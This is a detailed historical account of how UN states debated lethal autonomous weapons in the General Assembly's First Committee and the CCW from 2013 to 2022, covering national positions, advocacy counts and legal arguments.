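# Autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly's First Committee, 2013–2022

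## How autonomous weapons reached the First Committee in 2013

Autonomous weapons are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. States first raised them in the First Committee of the United Nations General Assembly, which handles disarmament and international security, in October 2013, when 16 states spoke about them. On 21 October 2022 Austria read a joint statement there on behalf of 70 states, and in December 2023 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on them, 78/241. The UN now usually calls them lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). In 2013 delegates more often said "lethal autonomous robots" or "fully autonomous weapons", and they had not agreed on a definition for any of these terms.

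### Two forums with different rules

Every UN member state has a seat in the First Committee, which meets each October. The session opens with a general debate, where states may speak on anything within the Committee's remit. Thematic debates follow, including one on conventional weapons. The Committee then acts on draft resolutions, which go to the full General Assembly for a final decision. In 2013, the general debate ran from 7 to 16 October and the thematic debates from 17 to 30 October, and the Committee acted on drafts between 31 October and 5 November, according to the United Nations' *General and complete disarmament* (2013). The Committee's chair, Ibrahim Dabbashi of Libya, counted 101 statements in the general debate and 241 in the thematic debates, according to the United Nations' *‘Record-Breaking’ Participation Defined First Committee Session, Says Chair at Closing* (2013). Autonomous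 weapons took up a very small share of these debates.

The First Committee can approve a draft resolution by majority vote. In 2013 it approved 53 drafts, 21 of them by recorded vote. One, on nuclear disarmament, passed by 129 votes to 28 with 19 abstentions, although France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all voted against it. Such resolutions do not legally bind states, which limits what a majority can achieve with them. But the General Assembly can also adopt the text of a treaty and open it for signature. In April 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international transfers of conventional arms, by a vote, after a UN conference had failed to reach consensus on it in March. Most delegates welcomed the result in October. The United Nations' *First Committee Speakers Greet Arms Trade Treaty as ‘Epoch-Making’ Achievement* (2013) records that Ecuador's delegate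 regretted that the treaty had not been adopted by consensus.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), by contrast, is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons through protocols, including one that bans blinding laser weapons. Only its parties take decisions. They meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Lithuania's delegate told the First Committee that 76 UN member states had still not joined. But the parties included major military powers whose weapons any rule would need to cover, and a new protocol would bind the states that accepted it. A vote in New York could go ahead without those powers, but it could not bind them.

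### From the Human Rights Council to New York

Autonomous weapons first came up at the UN as a human rights issue. In 2010 the special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who reports to the UN on unlawful killings, called for a group of experts to examine robotic weapons. The next rapporteur, Christof Heyns, repeated the proposal. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) defined "lethal autonomous robotics" as weapon systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. He noted that the US Department of Defense and the advocacy group Human Rights Watch both used this definition.

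Heyns thought it foreseeable that autonomous weapons could comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, in certain circumstances, and he reported some writers' view that they might even save lives. He objected partly because it might prove impossible to hold anyone legally responsible for an unlawful killing by a machine. He also objected on principle, arguing that a human being should make the decision to kill and bear the moral burden of it. If that is right, no level of technical performance can justify handing the decision to a machine.

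Heyns also argued that controls would be easier to agree before states had arsenals and investments to protect. Governments able to build these weapons said they did not envisage using them, but he noted that armed forces had at first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, then armed them once they saw an advantage in doing so. He therefore recommended that every state declare a national moratorium on at least the testing, production, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of the weapons until an international framework existed. He also recommended that the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights convene a panel of experts to report within a year.

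The Human Rights Council in Geneva debated these proposals on 30 May 2013. Twenty states spoke for up to three minutes each, according to *Consensus* (2013) by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that began work in April 2013 and seeks a treaty banning the weapons. The campaign is a party to the debate and also kept much of the record of who said what. None of the 20 states opposed further discussion. Pakistan supported a ban, and only the United Kingdom said it opposed both a ban and a moratorium. Brazil and France suggested continuing the discussion in the CCW, which would move the subject from human rights diplomacy to arms control.

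The Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters took up the subject that same summer. On 28 June, Brehm presented the campaign's concerns to the Board (*Article 36 briefing to UN Secretary General’s Advisory Board on Disarmament*, 2013). The Board recommended that the Secretary-General consider commissioning a study and then promote talks, either in an existing forum such as the CCW or in a new dialogue between governments within the UN. It had a modest outcome in mind, such as a code of conduct, a road map "or other tools" (United Nations, *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters*, 2013). The Secretary-General sent these conclusions to the General Assembly under an item on the First Committee's agenda, so delegates had the subject in their papers before the session began, and Switzerland cited the Board when it spoke.

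Delegates from at least 19 states attended at least one of two side events on 21 and 22 October, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigning at the UN in New York* (2013). At the first, Noel Sharkey of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control presented a statement signed by 272 scientists from 37 countries, and Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36 urged states to work out where to draw the line on human control over the use of force. At the second, Heyns said that no single forum could deal with the whole subject.

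On 29 October the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, gave the campaign's first address to the First Committee. She urged all states to develop and publish a policy, and asked CCW parties to adopt a broad mandate when they met in November. She cited the protocol on blinding lasers as a ban adopted before anyone had used the weapon, and she valued the access the CCW gave civil society. The campaign therefore supported work in the CCW in 2013, even though any one party could block the ban it wanted there.

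### What the 16 states asked for

By 31 October, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had found 16 states that had raised autonomous weapons in the First Committee, nine of them in their first public statement on the subject (*More states speak out at UN*, 2013). The campaign warned that more states may have spoken, because not all statements were online, so the total is best read as a minimum. A count based on the UN's press summaries would be lower. The summary for 30 October, *Nothing 'Conventional' about Conventional Weapons, First Committee Told* (United Nations, 2013), omits remarks on autonomous weapons by France, New Zealand and South Africa that the campaign quotes from that day. Thirteen of the 20 states from the May debate, including China and Russia, are not on the campaign's October list.

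| Main request in October 2013 | States |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on the weapons | Costa Rica, Egypt, Pakistan |
| Talks in the CCW | France, Greece, Japan, Netherlands, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States |
| Further discussion, or respect for existing law, without a firm choice of forum | Austria, Ecuador, India, Ireland, New Zealand, South Africa |

Costa Rica went furthest. Its delegate, Maritza Chan, called on states to consider national moratoria on developing, producing and using the weapons, much as Heyns had proposed, and to discuss an eventual prohibition. Egypt wanted regulations in place before any state developed or deployed them. Taken literally, this would amount to a moratorium until states agreed on the rules, but Egypt did not mention a ban. Pakistan, which had supported a ban in May, now spoke of bringing autonomous robots under international regulation, and warned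 the states ahead in the technology that others would acquire it too. Pakistan was the only one of the 16 states to name the General Assembly and its First Committee, alongside the CCW, as places to regulate them.

Most of the states that preferred the CCW said they did so because it brought military, legal and diplomatic expertise together. Greece also liked that its members included producers and users of weapons. The Greek delegate was making that point mainly about cluster munitions. Greece still wanted a CCW protocol on them, although other states had banned them in a separate treaty in 2008.

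States that agreed on the CCW as the forum differed somewhat over the purpose of the talks. Switzerland wanted a "structured intergovernmental dialogue". Japan thought it useful to begin with basic elements, including a definition, and the Netherlands backed an informal discussion. The United States supported an "informal, exploratory discussion", provided the mandate was right, and observed that some CCW parties had already built autonomous capabilities into weapon systems or were considering it. The United Kingdom, the only state to openly oppose a moratorium in May, said the issue was well within the CCW's "expert remit". The 2013 statements do not always show whether a state favoured the CCW because it hoped for a protocol or because it expected never to have to accept one.

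Of the remaining six, Austria pressed hardest. It asked for "urgent engagement by relevant UN forums" so that the weapons would not breach the IHL rules on proportionality and on distinguishing civilians from combatants. It had said nearly the same in the general debate. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from First Committee 2013* (2013) dates that earlier statement to 14 October, while the campaign dates it to 15 October, when the Committee did not meet. Ireland wanted the principles behind the Arms Trade Treaty to apply to future weapons as well. South Africa supported further discussion in a single sentence. In the campaign's paraphrase, India said that it remained committed to the CCW and saw a need to understand the humanitarian impact better. Later the same day, another Indian delegate mentioned lethal autonomous robotics while introducing a draft decision on science and technology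 in disarmament. No state put forward a draft on autonomous weapons themselves.

Four of the 16 (Austria, Costa Rica, Ecuador and Pakistan) raised the weapons together with armed drones. The link was obvious for Pakistan, where the United States was then carrying out drone strikes, and Costa Rica feared that greater autonomy would make the problems of drones worse. The Advisory Board had distinguished between the two that summer. Because a human operator controls existing armed drones in real time, the Board attributed the objections to how states used them, which is a matter of applying existing law. The design of a fully autonomous weapon might itself be the problem, which could call for disarmament measures. None of the seven states that favoured the CCW mentioned drones in the passages the campaign collected.

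### France and the CCW decision of November 2013

Ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel represented France in the First Committee and was about to chair the CCW's annual meeting in Geneva. On 8 October he told the Committee that autonomous weapons raised the question of "the place of Man in the decision to use lethal force". He said the subject needed a disarmament forum with military, legal and technical expertise and all the states concerned, but did not name one. *UN* (2013), published by Article 36, reported that France was then consulting other governments on adding the subject to the CCW's work. At the side event on 21 October, France said it would propose a mandate. On 30 October, speaking explicitly as the incoming chair, Simon-Michel said that the CCW met the criteria he had set out. The chair's proposal for an informal discussion, which the Netherlands endorsed, was therefore also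 a French proposal.

The chair could not impose anything, because any party could refuse. But the provisional agenda for the November meeting (United Nations, 2013) had no item on autonomous weapons, and somebody had to write a text and find support for it. France, which had suggested the CCW in May, was in the best position to do so.

Gandenberger (2013) covered the talks in *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* for Reaching Critical Will, whose parent organisation belongs to the campaign. On 11 November Simon-Michel proposed a three-day informal meeting of experts on "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". Cuba wanted to delete the reference to emerging technologies, but Israel and the United States objected. China then suggested adding "existing" technologies, without success. The wording mattered because "emerging" alone kept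 the focus on future weapons, while the campaign counted Israel and the United States among the countries already using robotic systems with some degree of autonomy. India secured a reference to the objectives and purposes of the CCW. Austria and Brazil insisted that the talks should not stop other UN bodies, such as the Human Rights Council, from acting.

The parties adopted the mandate by consensus on 15 November 2013, less than six months after the debate in the Human Rights Council, and extended the meeting to four days, 13 to 16 May 2014. It probably helped that the mandate was modest. It required experts to discuss the subject and the chair to report to the next annual meeting, but it didn't require anyone to negotiate a rule, and it included neither Costa Rica's moratoria nor Egypt's demand for regulation in advance. From then on, states did the detailed work in Geneva, where any party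 could block a decision, and commented on it in the First Committee in New York every October.

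## How many states spoke between 2014 and 2021

After 2013, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots went on counting the states that raised autonomous weapons in New York. Each autumn it published the number, usually with the states' names and extracts from their statements. It also kept a running total of the states that had spoken on the subject since 2013 in any forum, including the Human Rights Council and the CCW.

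| Session | States that raised autonomous weapons | States that had ever spoken, in any forum |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 16 | – |
| 2014 | 23 | – |
| 2015 | 32 | 62 |
| 2016 | 36 | 78 |
| 2017 | 34 | – |
| 2018 | 49 | 90 |
| 2019 | 42 | 93 |
| 2020 | 37 | 99 |
| 2021 | no known count | – |

The yearly figures up to 2018 appear together in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban* (2018). The campaign added the next two in *High-level concerns on killer robots at UN* (2019) and *75th UN Assembly* (2020). The count climbed to 36, slipped, jumped to 49 in 2018 and then fell two years running, so about as many states spoke in 2020 as in 2016. The running total hides this, because it can only go up: a state that spoke once in 2014 still counts in 2020. (The 78 for 2016, from the campaign's *Moving forward in 2016*, runs to the end of that year and so takes in a CCW conference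 in December.)

The speakers changed considerably from year to year. Only seven states are on all the campaign's lists for 2013 to 2015 and 2017 to 2020: Ecuador, France, India, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Austria, which read out the joint statement of 2022, is missing from the 2017 list. The United Kingdom and the United States are on every list except the one for 2020, from which Russia, Israel and Pakistan are also absent. The Committee met partly online that year because of the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have reduced the number of statements, but the campaign did not explain the drop.

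### Why the count peaked in 2018

The campaign's 2018 list has 21 states that were not on the 2017 list, and six states dropped off. Five of the 21 had never spoken on the subject before in any forum: El Salvador, Liechtenstein, Nepal, Thailand and Tunisia. All five wanted rules of some kind, and El Salvador and Liechtenstein wanted binding ones. The other 16 had spoken in an earlier year or in another forum, so most of the rise came from states returning to the subject.

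Several events earlier in 2018 had drawn delegates' attention to autonomous weapons. In May, Secretary-General António Guterres published an agenda for disarmament that offered to help states draw up new measures, such as "legally binding arrangements", to keep humans in control of the use of force. On 25 September, at the opening of the General Assembly, he called weapons that could select and attack a target on their own "morally repugnant". At the same opening, Pakistan's foreign minister called for new international law. Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, urged states to support "our initiative to ban fully autonomous weapons", although German officials later said that Germany was not pursuing a ban at that time. When delegates spoke in October, Ireland quoted Guterres's September speech and Mexico referred to his agenda.

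The campaign opened its report on the session with Guterres's outright call for a ban, but that call came too late to explain why 49 states spoke. He first made it in November, at a technology conference in Portugal, and repeated it at the Paris Peace Forum on 11 November. The First Committee had finished its thematic debates on 31 October, according to the United Nations' *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (2018), and the campaign's latest extract dates from 30 October.

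Attention from senior figures does not seem to have been enough to keep the number of states speaking from falling, either. Human Rights Watch, a member of the campaign, points out that Guterres has repeatedly urged a prohibition since 2018. In 2019 Maas and the French foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, persuaded at least 16 other foreign ministers to sign a political declaration that covered the subject. In 2020 Pope Francis and Austria's foreign minister both raised it at the opening of the Assembly. The number fell in both years. Of the five states new to the list in 2018, only Liechtenstein is on it for 2019, and only Liechtenstein and Nepal for 2020.

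More states spoke about autonomous weapons for the first time, though at a slower pace. Botswana, Kuwait, Lebanon and Romania did so in 2015; Libya, Namibia and San Marino in 2019; and Albania and Iceland in 2020.

### States that spoke through a group

The national count excludes statements by standing blocs, which the campaign listed separately, so a state missing from the count may still have spoken through a bloc. In 2014 the Non-Aligned Movement, the African Group, the Arab Group and the European Union supported further talks, according to the campaign's *Support at the United Nations in New York* (2014). The Nordic states joined them in 2015. The Arab Group spoke again in 2018, as did the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States. The European Union, the Non-Aligned Movement and the Nordic states raised autonomous weapons in every session from 2017 to 2020.

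The Non-Aligned Movement, with about 120 members, and the European Union, with 28 until the United Kingdom left in 2020, together made up roughly three quarters of the UN's membership. The national count can leave out states that spoke on behalf of a group. Indonesia delivered the Non-Aligned Movement's statement in 2015 and in each session from 2017 to 2020, yet it is on none of the campaign's national lists for those years. Iceland became a "first-time" speaker in 2020, although the Nordic countries had been raising the subject jointly since 2015.

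Still, a group statement is weaker evidence of a government's views than a statement of its own. The members have to agree on the text, which tends to make it general, and it often stays the same for years. The Non-Aligned Movement told the Committee in 2015, 2017, 2018 and 2020, in nearly identical words, that the weapons raised questions which states should examine thoroughly. Its requests for action in Geneva usually came only from members that had joined the CCW. In 2015 its members included Pakistan, which wanted a ban, and India, which wanted the talks to continue. It seems that most UN members had joined a statement of some concern by the middle of the decade, but far fewer cared enough to write their own paragraph about the weapons.

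### How far to trust the counts

A rising number of states speaking helped the campaign's case for a treaty, and the campaign was trying to increase that number. It met delegations during the sessions and held side events with Croatia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Austria in different years. In *Concern & support at First Committee* (2015), it linked the strong support that year to its own outreach. The count therefore reflects, to some extent, the campaign's work as well as governments' interest.

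The campaign's summaries sometimes went a little beyond what states had said. In 2018 it reported that Tunisia wanted autonomous weapons regulated before anyone used them. In the extract it printed, Tunisia called for regulation of the military use of artificial intelligence "with regard to autonomous weapons", but did not say when this should happen. However, the campaign published most of the passages it relied on, so readers can check much of its work.

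The campaign's counts contain some errors. *Outreach at the UN in New York*, its page on the 2017 session, gives 35 states for 2013, almost certainly by mistake, since its other pages give 16. For 2019 the campaign wrote "at least 41" in one place and "at least 42" in another. The list beneath has 42 names but omits Pakistan, although the page prints a long Pakistani statement calling for a treaty. It includes Egypt, whose extract discusses artificial intelligence without naming autonomous weapons. For 2020 the campaign wrote 37 above a list of 38 names. Two of the 38, Colombia and Poland, did not mention autonomous weapons in the passages it printed, and an unlisted state, probably Guatemala to judge by the wording, did. After these corrections, the totals are still 42 for 2019 and 37 for 2020. A margin of error of two or three states either way seems about right. The fall after 2018 is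 well outside that margin, but the dip from 36 to 34 in 2017 may not reflect a real change.

The campaign's counts may also be low because it stopped counting before the sessions ended. It published its 2014 figure on 28 October, with about a week left. It closed its 2015 list on 31 October, nine days before the end, and its 2017 list on 24 October. Later pages repeat all three figures unchanged. The effect of an early cut-off depends on when states spoke. Hunt (2016), in *Statement to the UN General Assembly First Committee*, counted 17 states for the campaign by 12 October, during the general debate, less than half of that year's final figure. In 2017, most of the remarks on the CCW fell between 18 and 23 October, so the campaign probably missed few speakers by stopping on the 24th. An early cut-off could explain a small part of the jump from 34 to 49, but hardly most of it.

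The campaign was also inconsistent about which speeches it counted. Some pages refer to the First Committee and others to the whole Assembly session, including the opening speeches by presidents and ministers. This probably makes little difference, because the dated extracts for 2018 and 2019 all come from October, after those speeches, and Germany and Pakistan, whose ministers gave opening speeches, also spoke in the Committee.

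A more serious problem is that every mention counts the same. In 2018, 2019 and 2020 Turkey used one sentence, which said that issues such as improvised explosive devices and LAWS "continue to be important". It was counted the same as Austria, which in 2019 called for treaty negotiations to start immediately. Russia was also counted in 2018, for calling the subject "extremely premature and speculative". The series is a reasonable guide to how many governments thought autonomous weapons worth mentioning, but it is of little use as a measure of support for a treaty.

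### The 2021 session

The campaign does not seem to have published a count for 2021. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from First Committee 2021* (2021) lists about 120 national statements in the general debate, between 4 and 12 October, along with statements by the five blocs that had raised the subject in 2015, but it does not show how many speakers mentioned autonomous weapons. Ousman Noor addressed the Committee on the subject on 8 October for the campaign, by then also known as Stop Killer Robots. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told delegates that it was "gravely concerned" about the unconstrained development of the weapons.

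Delegates had less time for the subject than in earlier years. They debated conventional weapons in the same three-day block as nuclear weapons, other weapons of mass destruction and outer space. The UN's press office led its summaries with other matters, as in *Delegates Highlight Disarmament Crisis Marked by Proliferating Weapons of Mass Destruction*. States could also submit thematic statements in writing, which the UN published in a separate compendium instead of the verbatim record. A count comparable to the earlier ones would have to cover both the record and the compendium.

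### The resolutions that touched the subject

Statements by states do not appear in the Assembly's decisions. Between 2014 and 2021 the Assembly adopted no resolution specifically on autonomous weapons, but two resolutions that it passed regularly referred to them.

One was the annual resolution on the CCW, which is mainly procedural. Poland, which introduced it in 2015 as the outgoing chair of the CCW's annual meeting, hoped that the Committee would adopt it by consensus "as in previous years". The Committee was still approving it without a vote in 2023, according to the United Nations (2023). CCW parties had set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in December 2016 to discuss autonomous weapons. In the December 2022 version of the resolution, the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2022), the Assembly noted "with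 satisfaction" that the group had met and adopted its reports, and recalled the parties' decision to continue its work with ten days of meetings in 2022. The Assembly expressed no view of the weapons themselves and asked for no action on them beyond what the parties had already agreed in Geneva.

India led the other resolution, on the role of science and technology in international security and disarmament. The United Nations had already used the title for *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (2003), which concerned guidelines for transferring technology with both civilian and military uses. In 2017 the Assembly passed a new resolution under the same title without a vote. By then India was also chairing the GGE. In the 2018 text the Assembly welcomed the GGE's report of that year. It also welcomed a report by the Secretary-General on new technologies,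 which listed "artificial intelligence and autonomous systems" first, followed by biology, missiles, space and materials. It asked him for an updated report, with an annex of states' views.

That update, document A/74/122, appeared in 2019. India told the Committee that it covered autonomous technologies alongside uncrewed aircraft, biology and chemistry, missiles, space, materials and information technology. In the December 2019 resolution, the Assembly took note of the update, welcomed the GGE's "discussions and progress" and requested another report. The next one, the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2020), again began its survey with artificial intelligence and autonomous systems. So for several years before resolution 78/241, the Assembly had been requesting reports that dealt partly with autonomy.

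That resolution, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), was the Assembly's first devoted to these weapons, though earlier ones had mentioned them. In it, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to autonomous weapons systems, which it had not done in the 2022 CCW text or the 2018 and 2019 science and technology texts. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General for a report on these weapons alone and put them on the agenda of its next session under their own name.

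## What the states wanted and where they disagreed

The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists four responses to autonomous weapons that governments had proposed in Geneva: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, further work on how existing law applies, and no new legal measures. States' statements in the First Committee between 2014 and 2021 divide in roughly the same way. New Zealand, however, told the Committee in 2018 that it was open to every option and did not think they were mutually exclusive, and some governments sounded milder in the Committee than in Geneva.

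### A treaty

Cuba, Ecuador and Pakistan were among the first states to raise the idea of a ban. In the 2015 statements that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots collected, Cuba seriously doubted that the weapons could comply with IHL, so it favoured a binding ban before anyone used them. It wanted the ban negotiated either at the UN or in the CCW. Ecuador wanted states to consider a ban at the CCW's 2016 review conference and not develop the weapons in the meantime.

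Pakistan made the fullest case for a ban, in 2017. It argued that any weapon that leaves life-and-death decisions to a machine is "by nature unethical", that such weapons would make states more willing to go to war, and that terrorists would probably acquire them. It called for a ban on further development and use, and for an immediate moratorium on production by the states developing them. In 2019 it softened its wording, asking for a treaty with "appropriate prohibitions and regulations", which would leave some autonomous weapons legal.

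Austria took longer to reach the same position. In 2013 it asked UN forums to engage with the issue urgently, and in 2015 it wanted deeper talks and a group of governmental experts. *Crunch Time* (2019), by PAX, a Dutch member of the campaign, dates Austria's call for a ban to the GGE's April 2018 meeting. That October, Austria told the First Committee that it was proposing a legally binding instrument to ensure human control over the "critical functions" of autonomous weapons, meaning the selection and attack of targets. It wanted states to act "before diplomacy is overtaken by facts". In 2020 it invited all states to a conference on the subject.

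Austria made the proposal jointly with Brazil and Chile in a working paper for the GGE, in which they sought a mandate to negotiate but did not offer a treaty text. Human Rights Watch (2018), which supported the proposal, said that negotiations would begin in 2019 and that the treaty would require meaningful human control. Brazil described the plan to the First Committee on 10 October as a positive obligation to keep human control, and on 29 October as a way to outlaw any weapon system without it. The two are nearly equivalent in practice, but the first puts the duty on people, which makes it less urgent to define the prohibited weapons. In the passage the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots printed from Chile's statement that month, Chile spoke of strengthening "a culture of responsibility and adherence to norms" but did not mention the proposal.

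Liechtenstein made the political case for going ahead without every state's agreement. In 2018 it said that the "principled resistance of very few States should not prevent the large majority" from setting new standards, and that such resistance had not prevented this on many other disarmament questions. A year later it suggested that bringing the GGE's discussions to the General Assembly might match the urgency many states felt. In 2019 Namibia became the 30th state to call for a ban, by the count of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It asked for a CCW protocol prohibiting the weapons and for rules on military drones, and its wording was very close to that used by Cuba the same day.

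### A political declaration

France and Germany proposed a legally non-binding declaration. Germany told the First Committee in October 2018 that it would be "a first step" and would commit states to the principle of human control over future weapons and full compliance with international law. Switzerland thought a declaration could set out key principles, guide the CCW talks and prepare practical measures without prejudging whether a treaty should follow. Italy also supported the idea, and Spain wanted to add a code of conduct under which states would exchange information and good practice. Poland, speaking in 2019 about emerging technologies in general, argued that treaties might not provide adequate solutions because the technology changes so fast.

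German foreign minister Heiko Maas called for a ban on autonomous weapons at the opening of the 2018 Assembly, but officials corrected him, saying that Germany was pursuing a declaration with France. German policy in 2018 was therefore to seek a non-binding commitment, whatever Maas hoped would follow.

In 2019, Maas and his French counterpart issued a declaration through an informal grouping called the Alliance for Multilateralism. It endorsed "developing a normative framework", which could mean either more guidelines or a treaty, and the campaign asked which was intended. Liechtenstein, which wanted binding rules, supported the declaration, and Finland, which had warned against a premature ban, used the same phrase to describe its own aim.

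Reporting from Geneva for Reaching Critical Will, Acheson argued in *New law needed now* (2018) that a declaration would be no easier to get than a treaty, because the United States and Russia rejected both and the forum worked by consensus. Events in 2021 supported this argument. *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, by Bruun, recounts that India, Turkey and the United States found the GGE chair's draft declaration too far-reaching. By then France and Germany had themselves gone further, and their proposals that year inspired the chair to suggest prohibiting fully autonomous weapons and regulating partially autonomous ones.

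### More talks under existing law

The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Australia and Finland all wanted the CCW to continue its work without a ban for the time being. The United Kingdom was the most direct, opposing in 2018 "a legal instrument or ban that would prejudice legitimate technological advances". Read strictly, this leaves room for a treaty that would not prejudice such advances, but the United Kingdom also wanted the GGE to keep its existing mandate, which did not include negotiations.

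Israel said in 2018 that it wanted to continue the "current discussion mandate" because states needed to understand more about what lay ahead. Australia pointed out that year that the GGE had not yet agreed on a definition, and in 2019 it hoped for additional guiding principles. The United States asked states in 2019 to study the "potential risks and benefits" of autonomous functions for compliance with IHL. In that statement it neither opposed nor supported a treaty.

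Finland opposed banning LAWS "if characteristics have not been agreed upon". In 2019 it sought a framework that every party could accept, with concrete results by 2021. That put it closer to France and Germany than to the United States, and Acheson listed Finland among the supporters of a declaration.

Several of these governments were blunter in Geneva. Human Rights Watch's *Support Grows for Killer Robots Ban* names Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States as strong opponents of any new treaty at the GGE's August 2018 meeting. In 2018 the United States opposed even a code of conduct, according to Acheson, but by 2021 it was promoting one.

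Supporters of this position argued that autonomy might make war less harmful. In 2018 the United States gave the GGE a paper titled "Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". In 2021 American delegates argued that greater accuracy and better protection in combat could improve ethical standards. If so, a ban written too early could rule out weapons that would have spared civilians. The Netherlands, which insisted on meaningful human control, also told the First Committee that autonomy could bring humanitarian benefits. But in 2018 most governments agreed that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, so nobody could show that they would perform this way in war.

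### Russia's opposition to early limits

Russia wanted to postpone a treaty and slow the talks themselves. In an October 2017 statement published by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, it called LAWS "quite a premature topic", opposed any attempt to speed up the GGE, and rejected "preventive limitations or prohibitions" on such weapons and the technology behind them. It went further in 2018, calling the subject premature and speculative, but the only surviving record of that remark is in notes the campaign marked as incomplete. Russia made the same argument at greater length in 2019, saying that there were no working models or samples, so states could not agree on the weapons' basic characteristics, and that states' views were too far apart for decisions.

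The objection has some merit, because lawmakers who have never seen a weapon may describe it badly. Acheson answered that the treaty was meant to prevent the weapons from being developed, so waiting until they existed would defeat its purpose.

Russia took part in the GGE and said it supported the discussions, but also limited them. The CCW's parties cut the group's meeting time for 2019 from ten days to seven at Russia's insistence, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In 2021 Russia argued that existing IHL was sufficient, though it would accept a non-binding manual or compendium of that law.

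### China and India

China moved towards supporting a treaty, but on a condition that could leave it with little effect. In 2017 it asked countries to obey the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict "while using LAWS", which implied that their use could be lawful. PAX counted China among the states that called for a ban in April 2018. In October 2019 China told the First Committee that a binding instrument on "fully-autonomous lethal weapon systems" was necessary to prevent automated killing by machines, but that states should first agree on the definition and scope. It also described these systems as future weapons that did not yet exist. A treaty limited to them, under a narrow definition, might not affect anything armed forces were already building. China repeated its support for a binding instrument in 2020, when it wanted the CCW talks to continue "with the purpose of negotiating"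 one.

India supported dealing with LAWS in the CCW. Its ambassador, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired the GGE in 2017 and 2018, and India told the First Committee that the CCW struck a "fine balance" between humanitarian concerns and military necessity. It also argued that addressing LAWS there would strengthen the convention. In 2015 it had asked states to consider how the spread of these weapons would affect international security, as well as whether they were legal. But Human Rights Watch (2021) placed India with Russia and the United States among the states that thought existing IHL was sufficient and opposed negotiating a treaty.

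### Whether existing law is enough

Governments agreed that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to autonomous weapons, but disagreed about whether it already requires a human to decide to attack. In Geneva in 2021, Austria, Brazil and the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that complying with IHL requires value judgements that cannot be left to a machine. France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that IHL does not explicitly require human involvement, and that giving some tasks to machines could improve compliance.

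Human Rights Watch argued that telling a lawful target from an unlawful one can depend on reading a person's behaviour and intentions, because fighters often wear no uniform and a uniformed soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender. It also argued that whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm depends on circumstances at that moment, which a programmer cannot fully foresee. Better machines might reduce these practical difficulties, but IHL would still cover only armed conflict, not policing, and deal mainly with the use of weapons, not their development and production.

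Mexico and the United Kingdom both argued that autonomous weapons would violate IHL, but they disagreed about whether new rules were needed. Mexico said in 2015 that such weapons could not, in principle, ensure respect for the IHL rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution. IHL would therefore already prohibit them, and states should regulate them before anyone used them indiscriminately. The United Kingdom said in 2017 that any system meeting its own definition of LAWS would "fall foul of IHL", yet it opposed a treaty the following year. Mexico saw a new rule as a way to make an existing prohibition effective, while on the British view it would add little and might also cover lawful systems.

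Human Rights Watch also argued that the disagreement was itself a reason for a treaty, since states that read the same law differently might field different weapons. This is only partly convincing, because states can clarify the law without making new law. Portugal proposed a non-binding compendium of the existing rules. The Philippines called this a "distraction", and Austria said that academics and civil society had already done the work. A compendium could help states that were unsure what the law required, but it could not create a duty of human control if the law did not already contain one.

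The ICRC changed its position during this argument. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, it told the First Committee in October 2020 that states urgently needed to agree on limits, but left open whether these should be binding rules, policy standards or best practices. A year later, the ICRC's *Statement at 76th United Nations General Assembly, First Committee General debate* (2021) recommended new binding rules. These would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to apply force against persons. They would strictly regulate all other autonomous weapons.

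The change mattered because the ICRC has a mandate to promote knowledge of IHL and prepare its development, so it was hard to accuse it of underrating the existing law. But France, the Netherlands and Switzerland disputed the legal feasibility of its proposal to limit the weapons' targets to military objects and exclude people.

### Whether rules can come before a definition

Governments with different aims called for a definition. In 2015, Israel asked what "autonomous weapon system" and "meaningful human control" meant. In 2018, Peru called for an urgent definition as the starting point for a process leading to a prohibition. Asking for a definition could be a way to stall, but it wasn't always. ICT4Peace (2018), a foundation that took part in the GGE, observed that some states used the lack of a common understanding to argue for more discussion, while others insisted on definitions of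 their own.

Autonomous weapons were hard to define. The GGE noted in 2018 that autonomy is a spectrum, that one weapon can have different degrees of it in different functions, and that any technical threshold would shift as technology advanced. Ireland wanted a working definition in 2017, but by October 2018 it said that the failure to agree on one should not delay efforts to deal with the weapons. Chile argued in 2021 that definitions could wait until treaty negotiations began.

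Supporters of a treaty could cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted even though they disagreed about whether existing law already banned the weapons. The precedent is imperfect because blinding lasers are one kind of weapon with a specific effect, while many kinds of weapon can have autonomous functions.

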